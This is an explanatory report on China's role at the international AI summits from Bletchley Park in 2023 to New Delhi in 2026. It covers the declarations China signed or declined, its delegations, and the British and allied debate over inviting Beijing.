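# China at the AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

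## The summit series, its documents and who speaks for China

The AI summit series began in November 2023, when Britain gathered ministers, companies and researchers at Bletchley Park, a country house north-west of London. South Korea, France and India have each hosted a summit since. The first two summits dealt mostly with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and the damage it might do. The French and Indian summits covered many more topics, including jobs, energy and access for poorer countries. China has attended all four. It joined the declarations of Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi, but not the statement that ministers issued in Seoul.

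| Summit | Date | Host | Main text | China's delegation | China on the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | Britain | Bletchley Declaration | Led by Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology | Yes |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with Britain | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Delegation to the ministers' session | No |
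| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | Led by Zhang Guoqing, vice premier | Yes |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | February 2026 (declaration dated 19 February) | India | New Delhi Declaration | Small delegation | Yes |

In Seoul, leaders of a smaller group of countries also met by video link and adopted a separate Seoul Declaration. China was not in that group, but it could have joined the ministers' text and did not. Accounts often conflate the two texts. Kong (2025), for example, writes simply in *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance* that China did not endorse the second summit's declaration.

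### How the series runs

The summit series has no treaty, charter, fixed membership or permanent staff, and each host decides whom to invite and what to discuss. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo with thirty authors, several of them at Chinese institutions, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) point out that this reverses the usual order. Governments normally found an organisation first, and its secretariat then calls the meetings, as with the annual UN climate conferences. Here the meetings came first, and any institution would have to grow out of them.

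The choice of host follows no rule. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) already named South Korea and France as the next two hosts. Tech Policy Press's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* notes that Switzerland was confirmed as the 2027 host only in New Delhi. During the same summit, the United Arab Emirates announced that it would co-chair the 2027 meeting in Geneva and host its own in 2028, according to Aletihad's *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026), though Tech Policy Press still treated that plan as unconfirmed.

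*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2025), described the series as turning from ad hoc gatherings into a more structured process. That description fits the calendar, but the evidence contradicts it on everything else. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, July 2026), an update to the earlier memo, still found informal structures, agendas that follow the host's priorities, and an ad hoc secretariat.

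The host of each summit therefore decides whether China is invited. A host can also invite China to one session and leave it out of another, as Britain did at Bletchley Park. The 2025 memo proposed a firmer basis for membership, a core group with published criteria such as a country's AI capabilities. Velasco and colleagues listed sixteen likely members, including China. They also warned that placing a secretariat inside an existing organisation might reduce trust in the series, and gave the example of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies to which China does not belong. They were still making the case a year and a half later.

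### What a signature amounts to

A declaration in this series is a text that governments agree to put their names to. "Signing" and "endorsing" mean the same thing. Parliaments do not ratify it, and no body checks whether anyone has acted on it.

The summit texts require little of governments. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments "affirm", "welcome", "note" and "resolve", and the nearest thing to a deadline is that they look forward to meeting again in 2024. Each government remains free to classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. The New Delhi text, as India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published it, uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The series does not cover military AI. The Paris text, which governments could read beforehand in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive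 and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has a footnote limiting it to civil uses, "in line with the approach of previous Summits".

Signing creates no legal duties, so a government that declines to sign must have political reasons. It may object to the wording, to the other signatories, or to what its signature would seem to concede.

The European Union's records for the Paris summit offer the easiest way to follow how a name gets onto the list. In November 2024 the European Commission told the member states that it meant to attend and to endorse any resulting statements as a "non-binding instrument", in EU officials' terms. The member states authorised it to negotiate on 2 December. According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the Commission then showed drafts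 to national delegations at three meetings in January, took written comments, and sent round a final version on 4 February. The vote closed on the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. All the member states voted in favour, though Italy, in a statement reproduced in the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025), reserved judgement on whether to join one of the projects in the text. The copy circulated the next day still read "XX countries" because nobody yet knew how many would take part.

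The India summit worked in much the same way. On 10 February 2026 EU delegations received a revised draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which listed the endorsers only as A, B and C. The published declaration differs from that draft by little more than corrections of spelling and grammar. So officials do most of the bargaining over words in the weeks beforehand, and delegations arrive with little left to decide except whether to endorse the text. Beijing publishes no comparable papers, so it is hard for outsiders to tell what Chinese negotiators asked for in any of these drafts or whether they got it.

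Signatories can also join after a summit ends, so counts taken on different days may differ. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the summit. The New Delhi text came out a day later than expected, endorsed by 88 countries and organisations, as Fortune reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). A few days later, the Free Press Journal counted 91 in *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and the Indian foreign ministry's list has 92.

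The lists of countries attached to the summit texts don't all mean the same thing. The Bletchley Park declaration listed "the countries represented", which included every government in the room. In Seoul, not every government that attended gave its agreement, and in New Delhi the names appeared under the heading "endorsing countries". A single summit can also produce several texts with different lists. On the second day at Bletchley Park, ten countries and the EU backed a plan for testing new models, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). China joined the declaration but did not back this plan.

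### Ministries and ranks

Several parts of the Chinese state claim a role in AI policy, and their aims differ somewhat. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) describes ministries that co-sign one another's rules and also compete for control of them. The State Council, China's cabinet, sets broad goals and leaves the ministries wide discretion over the details.

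The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research and development. In 2019 it set up a committee of experts from its own staff and from think tanks close to the government to work out ethical principles for AI research. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has more say over what companies may release. It led work on the binding rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic content. Qiao-Franco and van Beek place it on the stricter side of the domestic debate and the science and industry ministries on the more lenient side. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs has a smaller part in domestic rules, but publishes China's positions for foreign readers and runs the country's UN mission.

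The vice minister who went to Bletchley Park came from the ministry that steers research, not from the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. His attendance shows that Beijing was willing to discuss AI safety, but it is a weaker guide to what the regulator would later require of Chinese developers.

A vice minister is a deputy head of one ministry. A vice premier supervises several ministries as a deputy to the premier, who heads the State Council, and ranks two grades above a vice minister, with full ministers in between. The title "special representative" of Xi Jinping carries no rank, but it authorizes the holder to speak in the president's place on one occasion, which is useful at a meeting to which other countries send presidents and prime ministers. Zhang Guoqing was both vice premier and special representative in Paris, so RTHK (2025), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, is correct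 to call him vice premier, and Table.Media, in *AI summit in Paris* (2025), is also correct to call him special envoy.

These ranks partly reflect China's interest in the summits, but some of the rise in seniority between 2023 and 2025 is due to the format. The session China joined in Seoul, like the first day at Bletchley Park, was for ministers, while France set aside a day for heads of state and government, where a vice minister would have looked out of place.

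### The Global AI Governance Initiative

China had set out its position on AI governance before the first summit. On 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley meeting, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a gathering of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. A spokesperson outlined it the same day in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). On 23 October, China's ambassador to the UN sent it to the Secretary-General, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

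The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023) is a few pages of principles, four of which recur in almost everything Chinese officials have since told the summits.

- **Equal rights.** All countries, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", should have the same right to develop and use AI, and developing countries should have more of a voice in the rules.
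- **A role for the UN.** China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" about an international institution to govern AI. This is softer than a demand for such an institution, and the text is silent on its powers.
- **Testing by risk.** Governments should promote a system for testing and assessing AI according to its level of risk. Developers should make their systems easier to explain and predict, and keep them under human control.
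- **No technology barriers.** China opposes "exclusive groups" that keep others from developing AI, and the disruption of supply chains through monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures".

The Initiative overlapped with British aims on testing, since the Bletchley Declaration also calls on developers of powerful models to test them. The Initiative does not specify who would do the testing, which models they would test, or what should follow from a bad result. Qiao-Franco and van Beek observe that this and a similar Chinese initiative on data commit nobody to anything specific, but they let China claim the moral high ground and they appeal to countries that usually have little influence over international norms. The principle of sovereignty, which runs through the text, also has a domestic side. China wants foreign suppliers of AI to obey local law and opposes the use of AI to sway public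 opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems".

The fourth demand was surely aimed at the United States, which restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China and tightened those rules on 17 October 2023, the day before Xi spoke. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) describes the passage on barriers and coercive measures as an apparent nod to Washington. The one-day gap is only limited evidence that the new rules prompted the demand, because Washington had imposed the first version of these controls a year earlier, and Qiao-Franco and van Beek date China's campaign for equal benefits and equal participation to around 2019. The new rules probably affected how the speech was received more than what it said.

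Officials in China moved quickly to apply the Initiative at home. At a standards conference held from 1 to 4 November 2023, a bureau director of the Cyberspace Administration proposed using it as a guiding framework for technical standards and promoting it at major events, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. The conference overlapped with the Bletchley summit, where the science ministry was representing China.

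### One word for safety and security

English speakers in this field usually distinguish AI safety, which concerns accidents and systems that escape control, from AI security, which concerns attackers, theft and the interests of the state. Chinese has one everyday word for both, *anquan* (安全). Qiao-Franco and van Beek explain that when Xi speaks of the *anquan* of AI, he is referring to national security as well as to whether the technology works properly or harms its users.

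The same Chinese word can be translated as "safe" or "secure", and translators choose differently. In Qiao-Franco and van Beek's translation, Xi told the party leadership in 2018 that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable". In the foreign ministry's English version of the 2023 Initiative, the aim is AI that is "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". The word "safety" does not appear in the ministry's translation, so a reader who searched it for a Chinese position on AI safety would conclude there was none. The translation also says that AI developers must ensure "social security", which is misleading because the phrase has nothing to do with pensions here and means something closer to public safety and order.

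Official names are also translated inconsistently. An "AI Security Governance Committee" was formed under the Cyberspace Administration in October 2023, and in September 2024 China's committee for cybersecurity standards issued an "AI Safety Governance Framework". Both names contain the same Chinese phrase, *anquan zhili*.

A Chinese official who endorses work on *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", may have in mind runaway models, leaked data, political content online or all of these. Translating the word as "safety" can suggest more agreement with British or American researchers than exists, while "security" can hide agreement that does exist, for instance on keeping AI under human control. Translation into Chinese can also hide differences between English texts. The governments at Bletchley Park wrote mostly of "safety", while the New Delhi declaration has a section on "Secure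 and Trusted AI" and does not mention safety at all. This marked change of subject in English can disappear in Chinese if *anquan* is used for both words.

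## Whether to invite Beijing: the argument in Britain and among its allies

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the first summit in June 2023 and said it would be open to "like-minded" countries, a phrase that usually means democracies and allies. Few people would have taken it to include China. By late October China had accepted an invitation, and British ministers had spent more than a month explaining why they had invited it.

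News that Britain would probably invite China emerged in late August, according to POLITICO's *U.K. Chancellor Jeremy Hunt defends China’s invitation to AI summit*. On 30 August James Cleverly visited Beijing, the first foreign secretary to do so in five years. The next day a House of Commons committee recommended a different approach, in which "like-minded countries who share liberal, democratic values" would group together to defend one another against hostile uses of AI, as Bloomberg's *UK MPs Propose Allies Form AI Union to Guard Against Adversaries* (2023) reported. It then emerged that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for China, an accusation he denied.

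Cleverly confirmed the invitation on 19 September, during the Westminster spy row. He said that "we cannot keep the UK public safe from the risks of AI" while excluding one of the leading nations in the technology (Hughes, 2023, *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row*). When reporters asked whether China now counted as like-minded, Sunak's spokesman did not say yes. He called China an authoritarian country and a "significant challenge", and said that Britain engaged with it only when the British public stood to gain. This was already government policy. The 2023 review of foreign policy had called China an "epoch-defining" challenge while leaving room for "open, constructive and predictable relations", and Chatham House thought the invitation was consistent with that approach.

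Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, argued for engaging with China at the UN General Assembly in New York three days later. "I don't think we can have meaningful multilateralism without engaging with China," he told the Financial Times, in an interview that Asian Lite's *AI a danger for multilateralism, says Dowden* (2023) reprinted at length. He said Britain would obviously differ with "less liberal democratic models", but that was no reason to refuse to deal with them. He was still "working through" exactly what China would attend.

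Sunak himself defended the invitation on 26 October, a week before the summit. In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he said there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers. He added that inviting China might not have been the easy thing to do, but it was right.

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, published a letter to him the same day asking him to withdraw the invitation. She wrote that she was "deeply disturbed" that Britain would welcome a state that had "used and abused technology to aid its oppression of millions", and that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". Dowden, as digital secretary in 2020, had ordered the Chinese company Huawei's equipment out of Britain's 5G networks, and Truss thought the same reasoning should have applied to the invitation. City A.M.'s *‘No reasonable person’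 can expect China to play by AI rules* quotes the letter at length, including her claim that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit, "given their cavalier attitude to international law". Downing Street replied that its position had not changed.

Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said the policy "smells of appeasement". But not all of the party's China hawks agreed with Truss. Bob Seely, who had pressed for a tougher line on Beijing, called the invitation "broadly good news" (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*). Tobias Ellwood, chair of the Commons defence committee, had argued for inviting China before the government said it would. Prominent people objected loudly, but it's hard to find evidence that most Conservative MPs agreed with them.

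### What Washington, Brussels and Tokyo wanted

POLITICO reported that American and EU officials would have preferred China to stay away. Adrienne Watson, a spokesperson for the US National Security Council, later said that "the United States is fine with China attending the summit". Both could be true, since officials may dislike an idea but decide that opposing it in public isn't worth a quarrel with the host. It was common at the time to claim that the EU "objected", but the only evidence is the report of what its officials privately preferred, which is weak support for that claim.

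Japan's position is clearer. Nikkei, the Japanese business newspaper, cited Japanese and British government sources as saying that Tokyo had told London it would not support an invitation. *UK and Japan spar over inviting China to global AI summit* (2023), in the Chinese state tabloid Global Times, relayed Nikkei's report in English. Global Times plainly welcomed a split in the G7, the group of large rich democracies, but the details it took from Nikkei are specific. Japan thought it too early to bring China into top-level talks before the G7 had reached some consensus of its own, and there were alternative proposals for separate meetings, one limited to G7 leaders. The G7 had begun work on rules for generative AI in Hiroshima that May, under Japanese leadership.

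So Japan objected more to the timing of China's invitation than to China's fitness to attend. Other governments shared this objection. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, wrote in The Wire China just after the summit that many like-minded countries had wanted to settle their own approach to frontier AI before working out how to include an authoritarian state.

### The case for inviting China

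Bradford (2023), a legal scholar who compares how different powers regulate technology, called the invitation the biggest decision facing British officials. The most careful early case for sending one came out of a workshop held by GovAI, a British research organisation, and written up by Garfinkel and Heim, in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*

The case for inviting China starts from the fact that it builds advanced models. Garfinkel and Heim ranked it as the world's third major AI power, and wrote that unsafe development there could threaten every other country. A reasonable reply in 2023 was that Chinese models hardly reached anyone outside China. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had been one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, told MPs a week afterwards that Chinese companies had no customers abroad and Western AI companies had none in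 China. They were "in two separate universes", he said in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). If that were so, Britain could leave Chinese models to Chinese regulators. That reply no longer holds, because Chinese models are now used abroad. In August 2026 Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) described them as having a broad following around the world, citing Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

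Another argument for inviting China was that the dangers of AI cross borders. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), later arguing for British cooperation with China, wrote that no government wants a terrorist to be able to build a bioweapon easily, whichever country's model helped. Viscount Camrose, Britain's minister for AI, told City A.M. that the world could not have one Chinese method of ensuring safety and another for everyone else.

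The best answer is that sharing a danger doesn't make a government candid about it. Air Street Press, the publication of an AI venture investor, made this point in the fullest case against the invitation published in 2023. It cited the suppression of doctors' early warnings about Covid-19, a four-month cover-up of SARS in 2002, and years of silence about blood transfusions contaminated with HIV. This is a good reason not to rely on Beijing to report its own AI accidents, but a much weaker reason to keep Chinese officials out of meetings where others explain what can go wrong, because everyone benefits if those officials understand the danger, even if they offer nothing in return.

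The last step in the argument is that rules made without China will fail. The GovAI workshop supported this with a point about timing. The G7 and the OECD exclude China by default, and the UN moves slowly, so the summit might be the only useful place to include China. A country is also more likely to accept a framework it can regard as partly its own work, which is harder to achieve if it joins at the second or third meeting. And Chinese AI policy still had some "plasticity" in 2023, which it might lose once Beijing had written its own rules. Jeremy Hunt, the chancellor, made a simpler case to POLITICO, saying that without engagement the world would divide into separate regimes for AI, as it already had for the internet.

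Air Street Press replied that there were no rules yet for China to undermine or rescue. It argued that democracies hadn't agreed whether they were trying to prevent catastrophes, set standards for fair use or widen access to the technology, and that it seemed reckless to bring in an adversary that knew exactly what it wanted. This repeats the Japanese argument about sequence. It is a serious argument, but it assumes that China would later sign up to what others had settled, and Chinese governments have complained for years about groups that set rules without them.

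### The case against

Truss's main claim was that China would not keep its word. Air Street Press pointed to market-opening commitments that China made when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and, in its view, still had not met. But as Clifford told MPs, the Bletchley Declaration created no formal obligations for China to break. This answers most of the objection. It also weakens the government's case for inviting China, because a signature that commits China to so little is less valuable. Truss's concern would matter far more for an agreement with binding obligations and inspections.

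Nobody in government disputed that China uses AI for repression, including the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Hunt said that Britain would be "very open" about practices it found unacceptable and that talking did not mean compromising its values. The better defence is that the topics can be separated, since two governments can discuss the dangers of bioweapons without agreeing about censorship. This defence works less well for common standards. Chinese rules require generated content to reflect "Socialist Core Values", and anyone drafting an international standard for safe output would have to take some position on that. Clifford, who had worked with Chinese officials over the summer, thought China's regulations "much more stringent" than anything in the West, partly because a state without free speech has to restrict its models more tightly.

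Duncan Smith objected on grounds of legitimacy, saying that engaging with Beijing "only makes us look weak". Air Street Press made a more developed version of the objection, based on China's record at the UN's telecommunications agency. It said China had tried to move decisions about internet standards to the agency from bodies in which companies and engineers also have a say, and had made delegates from Chinese companies take their phones into the voting booth to prove they had voted as instructed. It conceded that most of these efforts failed because democracies rallied against them, which they could do only because they were in the same organisation as China. The comparison is also loose, because AI summits hold no votes and set no binding standards.

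Despite his support, Seely worried that China would "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing". Camrose answered that the summit would discuss only safety, and that Britain would share advances in the technology only with "our allies". That distinction is reasonable for a general discussion of risks, but it is harder to maintain for testing, because people who test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or pathogens learn a good deal about what it can do.

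Garfinkel and Heim reported that, with Chinese representatives present, some topics might not be "as freely explored", there might be more discord, and other guests might be less keen to come. This objection probably influenced the summit's design more than any other. To address it, they suggested holding side meetings for smaller groups.

### Partial participation

The British government adopted roughly that remedy. In the week of Cleverly's announcement, Hunt told POLITICO that China would join the summit's broad discussion of risks but not a session on government testing of new models, which would be restricted to like-minded countries. Sunak had first used the label "like-minded" for the whole summit.

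Clifford told MPs that officials had always intended such a session and that there had been no disagreement with China about it. He said testing before release was "quite intrusive" and suited countries that shared values, had long cooperated on security and had the companies concerned in their own jurisdictions. Triolo instead remembered a "strange compromise" reached after China had appeared to be shut out of the second day altogether. Forrest and Devlin also wrote, a week before the summit, that China would be absent from the second day. China's delegate ultimately attended one of the two ministerial meetings that day. Clifford may well be right about what officials planned, but if so, they had not explained it to the public.

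People on both sides disliked the result. In September, China Daily had already said in an editorial that Sunak's government would be "politicizing AI" if it held the summit without Beijing's full participation. Chinese observers quoted by Global Times (2023) on the eve of the meeting called its agenda "tinted with exclusiveness". In the West, a writer for the left-wing site MR Online mocked China's "shrunken role" and said it would have been absurd to leave the Soviet Union out of comparable discussions. Duncan Smith opposed engagement in principle and did not see a shorter visit as an improvement.

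The compromise addressed the worries about candour and information, but it gave up part of what the GovAI workshop had hoped to gain. The reason to invite China at the start was to have it see itself as a co-author of the rules, and it was unlikely to see a testing agreement that others had negotiated without it that way. Triolo expected Beijing to regard such agreements as branded "like-minded" and to hesitate before letting Chinese companies join them.

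The arrangement did Sunak little harm at home. Gill, writing for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, judged in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that he had ridden out the controversy. Elon Musk helped by calling China's involvement "essential".

### From Vance's warning to the debate of 2026

US Vice President JD Vance revived the argument at the Paris summit in February 2025, saying that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces, spy on people and spread propaganda. "Partnering with such regimes, it never pays off in the long term," he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI*. Morningstar's *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* took this as an appeal to other countries not to work with China on AI.

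Truss doubted that China would honour a summit text, whereas Vance was talking about the technology itself, and promised in the same passage to protect American chips and to "close pathways to adversaries". A government can hold Vance's view and still talk to Beijing about accidents, as the Trump administration came to do. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), written from Tsinghua University in Beijing, recounts that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to open an official dialogue on AI.

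Supporters of engagement could by then also point to WAICO, an intergovernmental AI organisation based in Shanghai, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 founding members and outside the UN system (Caixin Global, *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). On one reading, WAICO is a result of excluding China. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, described it as an apparent response to Pax Silica, an American-led group of 24 countries formed to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. By contrast, *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, from CEIAS, a Central European institute of Asian studies, treats parallel institutions under Chinese leadership as Beijing's own long-term ambition.

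The summits are poor evidence for the first reading, because China attended every one and founded WAICO anyway. If exclusion played a part, it was exclusion from the supply of chips, which a bigger role at Bletchley Park would not have changed. Visitors to Shanghai that July heard that export controls and American blacklists of Chinese companies had become the main grievance, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

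The main dispute now is how far to believe Chinese officials when they talk about AI safety. MIRI, an American nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, makes the hopeful case in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The memo collects statements going back to 2017, including Xi's call in July 2026 to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". It shows that senior people have said such things repeatedly and in public, but a list of promising remarks can't show how the same government acts when safety would require it to give something up.

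Sceptics focus instead on China's political system. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) accepts that dialogue about catastrophic risks is worthwhile, but argues that the Communist Party's goals constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Wang's *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026) adds that Chinese models carry the party's information controls wherever they are adopted. Wang's *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) attributes the quiet of the domestic debate to "control, not consent". If so, that quiet is weak evidence that the Chinese public agrees with official policy.

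These writers disagree less than they seem to. MIRI worries about AI escaping human control, while the sceptics worry about a state using AI to control people. A government could be sincere about the first while doing the second, and its desire for control might make it fear a runaway system more. That would make China a plausible partner on a narrow set of dangers but a bad one on standards for what models may say. Even on those dangers, sincerity may not be enough. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, another Tsinghua scholar, acknowledges that a safety pledge "without external verification offers scant reassurance" in Washington, and thinks it a mistake to wait for trust before cooperating.

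### How the predictions of 2023 fared

China attended the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, though this had been in doubt. A week before, Sunak said he could not be certain that China would come, and Chatham House thought Beijing was leaving itself room to withdraw after the new American chip controls.

China's presence did not obviously deter other guests, which had been a worry at the GovAI workshop. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2023) listed 27 governments besides the host, and Japan, the ally whose objection is best documented, sent one of that ministry's parliamentary vice-ministers. Several leaders stayed at home. Bloomberg's *Sunak’s AI Guest List Risks Falling Short as Leaders Hold Back* (2023) reported that by 21 October Joe Biden, Olaf Scholz and Justin Trudeau were planning to skip the meeting, but it did not link their absence to China.

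Garfinkel and Heim also expected export controls only to delay China's ability to build dangerous models. That looks right so far. The Asia Society's visitors found that Chinese laboratories still lacked enough of the best chips but had adapted to the shortage, partly by using more of their engineers' time.

Their idea that 2023 might be a "unique and fleeting" opening has held up less well as a claim about access. China kept coming to the summits, and American and Chinese officials held a formal dialogue on AI in May 2024. Triolo had predicted that Biden and Xi would set up something similar. The subtler claim, that early inclusion would make China readier to adopt common frameworks, is harder to judge because nobody can observe how China would have behaved without an invitation.

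Truss's prediction is the hardest to judge, because the declaration contained no commitments that China could break. The closest thing to a test is the next summit, in Korea, where the result was mixed. China took part, as Clifford had told MPs he expected, but it did not join the ministers' statement.

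## Bletchley Park, 2023: what China attended, said and signed

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, came to Bletchley Park with a delegation. Reuters reported beforehand that it would include foreign ministry officials and people from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, and the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent. Wu spoke at the opening plenary on 1 November 2023. The official programme, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), had set aside part of that session for "nations at the frontier of AI development", which put China in the same class as the United States.

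Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, shared the stage with him. Her department had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China two weeks earlier (Henshall, *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, 2023). Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, opened the plenary. She called the Chinese officials' attendance a "massive" gesture, according to NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023).

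### Wu's speech

Wu took most of his speech from the Global AI Governance Initiative, in places almost word for word. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) reported that he called for a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and said governments should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Both phrases are in the Initiative, which is quoted in *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI. These proposals suited the hosts, who also wanted models tested and under control.

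Wu's requests were less comfortable for other governments. According to Reuters, he said that all countries, large or small, had "equal rights to develop and use AI". He asked governments to share their knowledge of AI and make the technology "available to the public on open source terms", meaning that anyone could download and adapt it. *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* (Gale and Xing, 2023), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported that he also wanted developing countries to have more say in how the world governs AI.

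Bill Drexel, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, told Henshall that the line about equal rights alluded to the American chip controls. He is very likely right, since the Initiative contains a similar complaint. Drexel took Wu's request for open release as another sign of tension, because China benefits from the practice and some people in the West had begun to worry that it would put powerful models in the wrong hands. But there was no consensus against open release at the summit. In its summary of the two days, the UK government recorded a debate in which participants thought open models might be a particular danger but might also help innovation and transparency.

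The English reports of Wu's remarks are not a reliable guide to his exact words. Reporters worked from an official translation, and their versions differ. Reuters has Wu offering to contribute to an international mechanism with "global participation", while Concordia AI has "broad participation". RTHK quotes him promising benefits for all "on the condition of ensuring social security", the same misleading English phrase that the foreign ministry used in its translation of the Initiative.

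After the plenary, participants split into roundtables, including one on the loss of human control over advanced AI. *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, states that the delegation took part in discussions "on AI safety and other issues" and would hold talks with individual countries, but it does not name the roundtables or the countries. Wu's prepared speech is therefore much better documented than anything Chinese officials said in the roundtables or talks.

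### The other Chinese guests

*AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's list of confirmed attendees, includes four Chinese organisations. Alibaba and Tencent are among the 40 companies and industry bodies, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI are among the 46 academic and civil society groups. Baidu is not on the list, although Henshall described its Ernie Bot as China's equivalent of ChatGPT.

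Some Chinese scientists were asking for much more than Wu did. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, an article published by 24 experts in late October, warned that humans could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI and called on governments to register the most advanced models and test them for dangerous capabilities. Four of the 24 were Chinese, including Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Two of the others, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, sat on the expert committee on AI governance at Wu's science ministry, according to Concordia AI. Wu did not repeat the article's proposals at the plenary. Drexel told Henshall he wouldn't be surprised if the authors had cleared the article with officials first, though he was guessing.

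### The text that China joined

Governments had settled the Bletchley Declaration before the summit opened, Gale and Xing reported, so nothing Wu said at the plenary could have changed it. In it, the governments welcomed "development-orientated approaches" that would help poorer countries build up their own AI capacity, which is close to what Wu wanted. The declaration does not mention open-source release or an equal right to develop AI. It refers to the United Nations only in connection with the Sustainable Development Goals, whereas the Initiative gives the UN a larger role.

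The passage on frontier AI is the most significant for China. The governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said the danger could come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system pursue what people actually want. The Initiative had already covered human control and misuse by terrorists, but at Bletchley Park China endorsed a much more specific description of the risks, written in the vocabulary of British and American researchers.

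The definition of the frontier made this easier to accept. It covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and their developers bear a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. Jeffrey Ding, a professor at George Washington University, told Henshall that ChatGPT sometimes beat Ernie Bot even when users wrote in Chinese. Read literally, the definition therefore placed this responsibility mainly on American companies in 2023, and it extends to more Chinese companies as their models catch up.

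The governments also resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". The word "inclusive" gave China grounds to expect a place in the network. But the same sentence allows for "multilateral, plurilateral and bilateral collaboration", and "plurilateral" means among some countries but not all. A government that wanted to work only with its allies could therefore cite the sentence too.

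The Declaration mentions national differences twice. In the second mention, the governments promised to build "respective risk-based policies" while recognising that their approaches might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". This wording did not require China to change its existing approach. On 11 October a Chinese standards committee had issued a draft that would require companies to put 1,000 test questions to a chatbot and at least 90% of the answers to pass. The draft lists 31 kinds of security problem, including content that violates socialist core values, and Concordia AI observed that it did not focus on frontier safety. Beijing could describe such rules as a risk-based policy without contradicting the Declaration.

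The Declaration also lists human rights as one of several matters that need "to be addressed". Sihao Huang, a researcher at Oxford, told Henshall that China's surveillance at home was "somewhat counter to the values that they sign up to" in many international agreements. The Declaration gives other signatories no way to press China on human rights.

No clause of the declaration requires a government to test a model, license a developer, report an accident or let foreign inspectors into a laboratory. The governments only "encourage" companies to explain how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. China and the United States could both sign without changing any domestic rules. The United States made no promises about chips.

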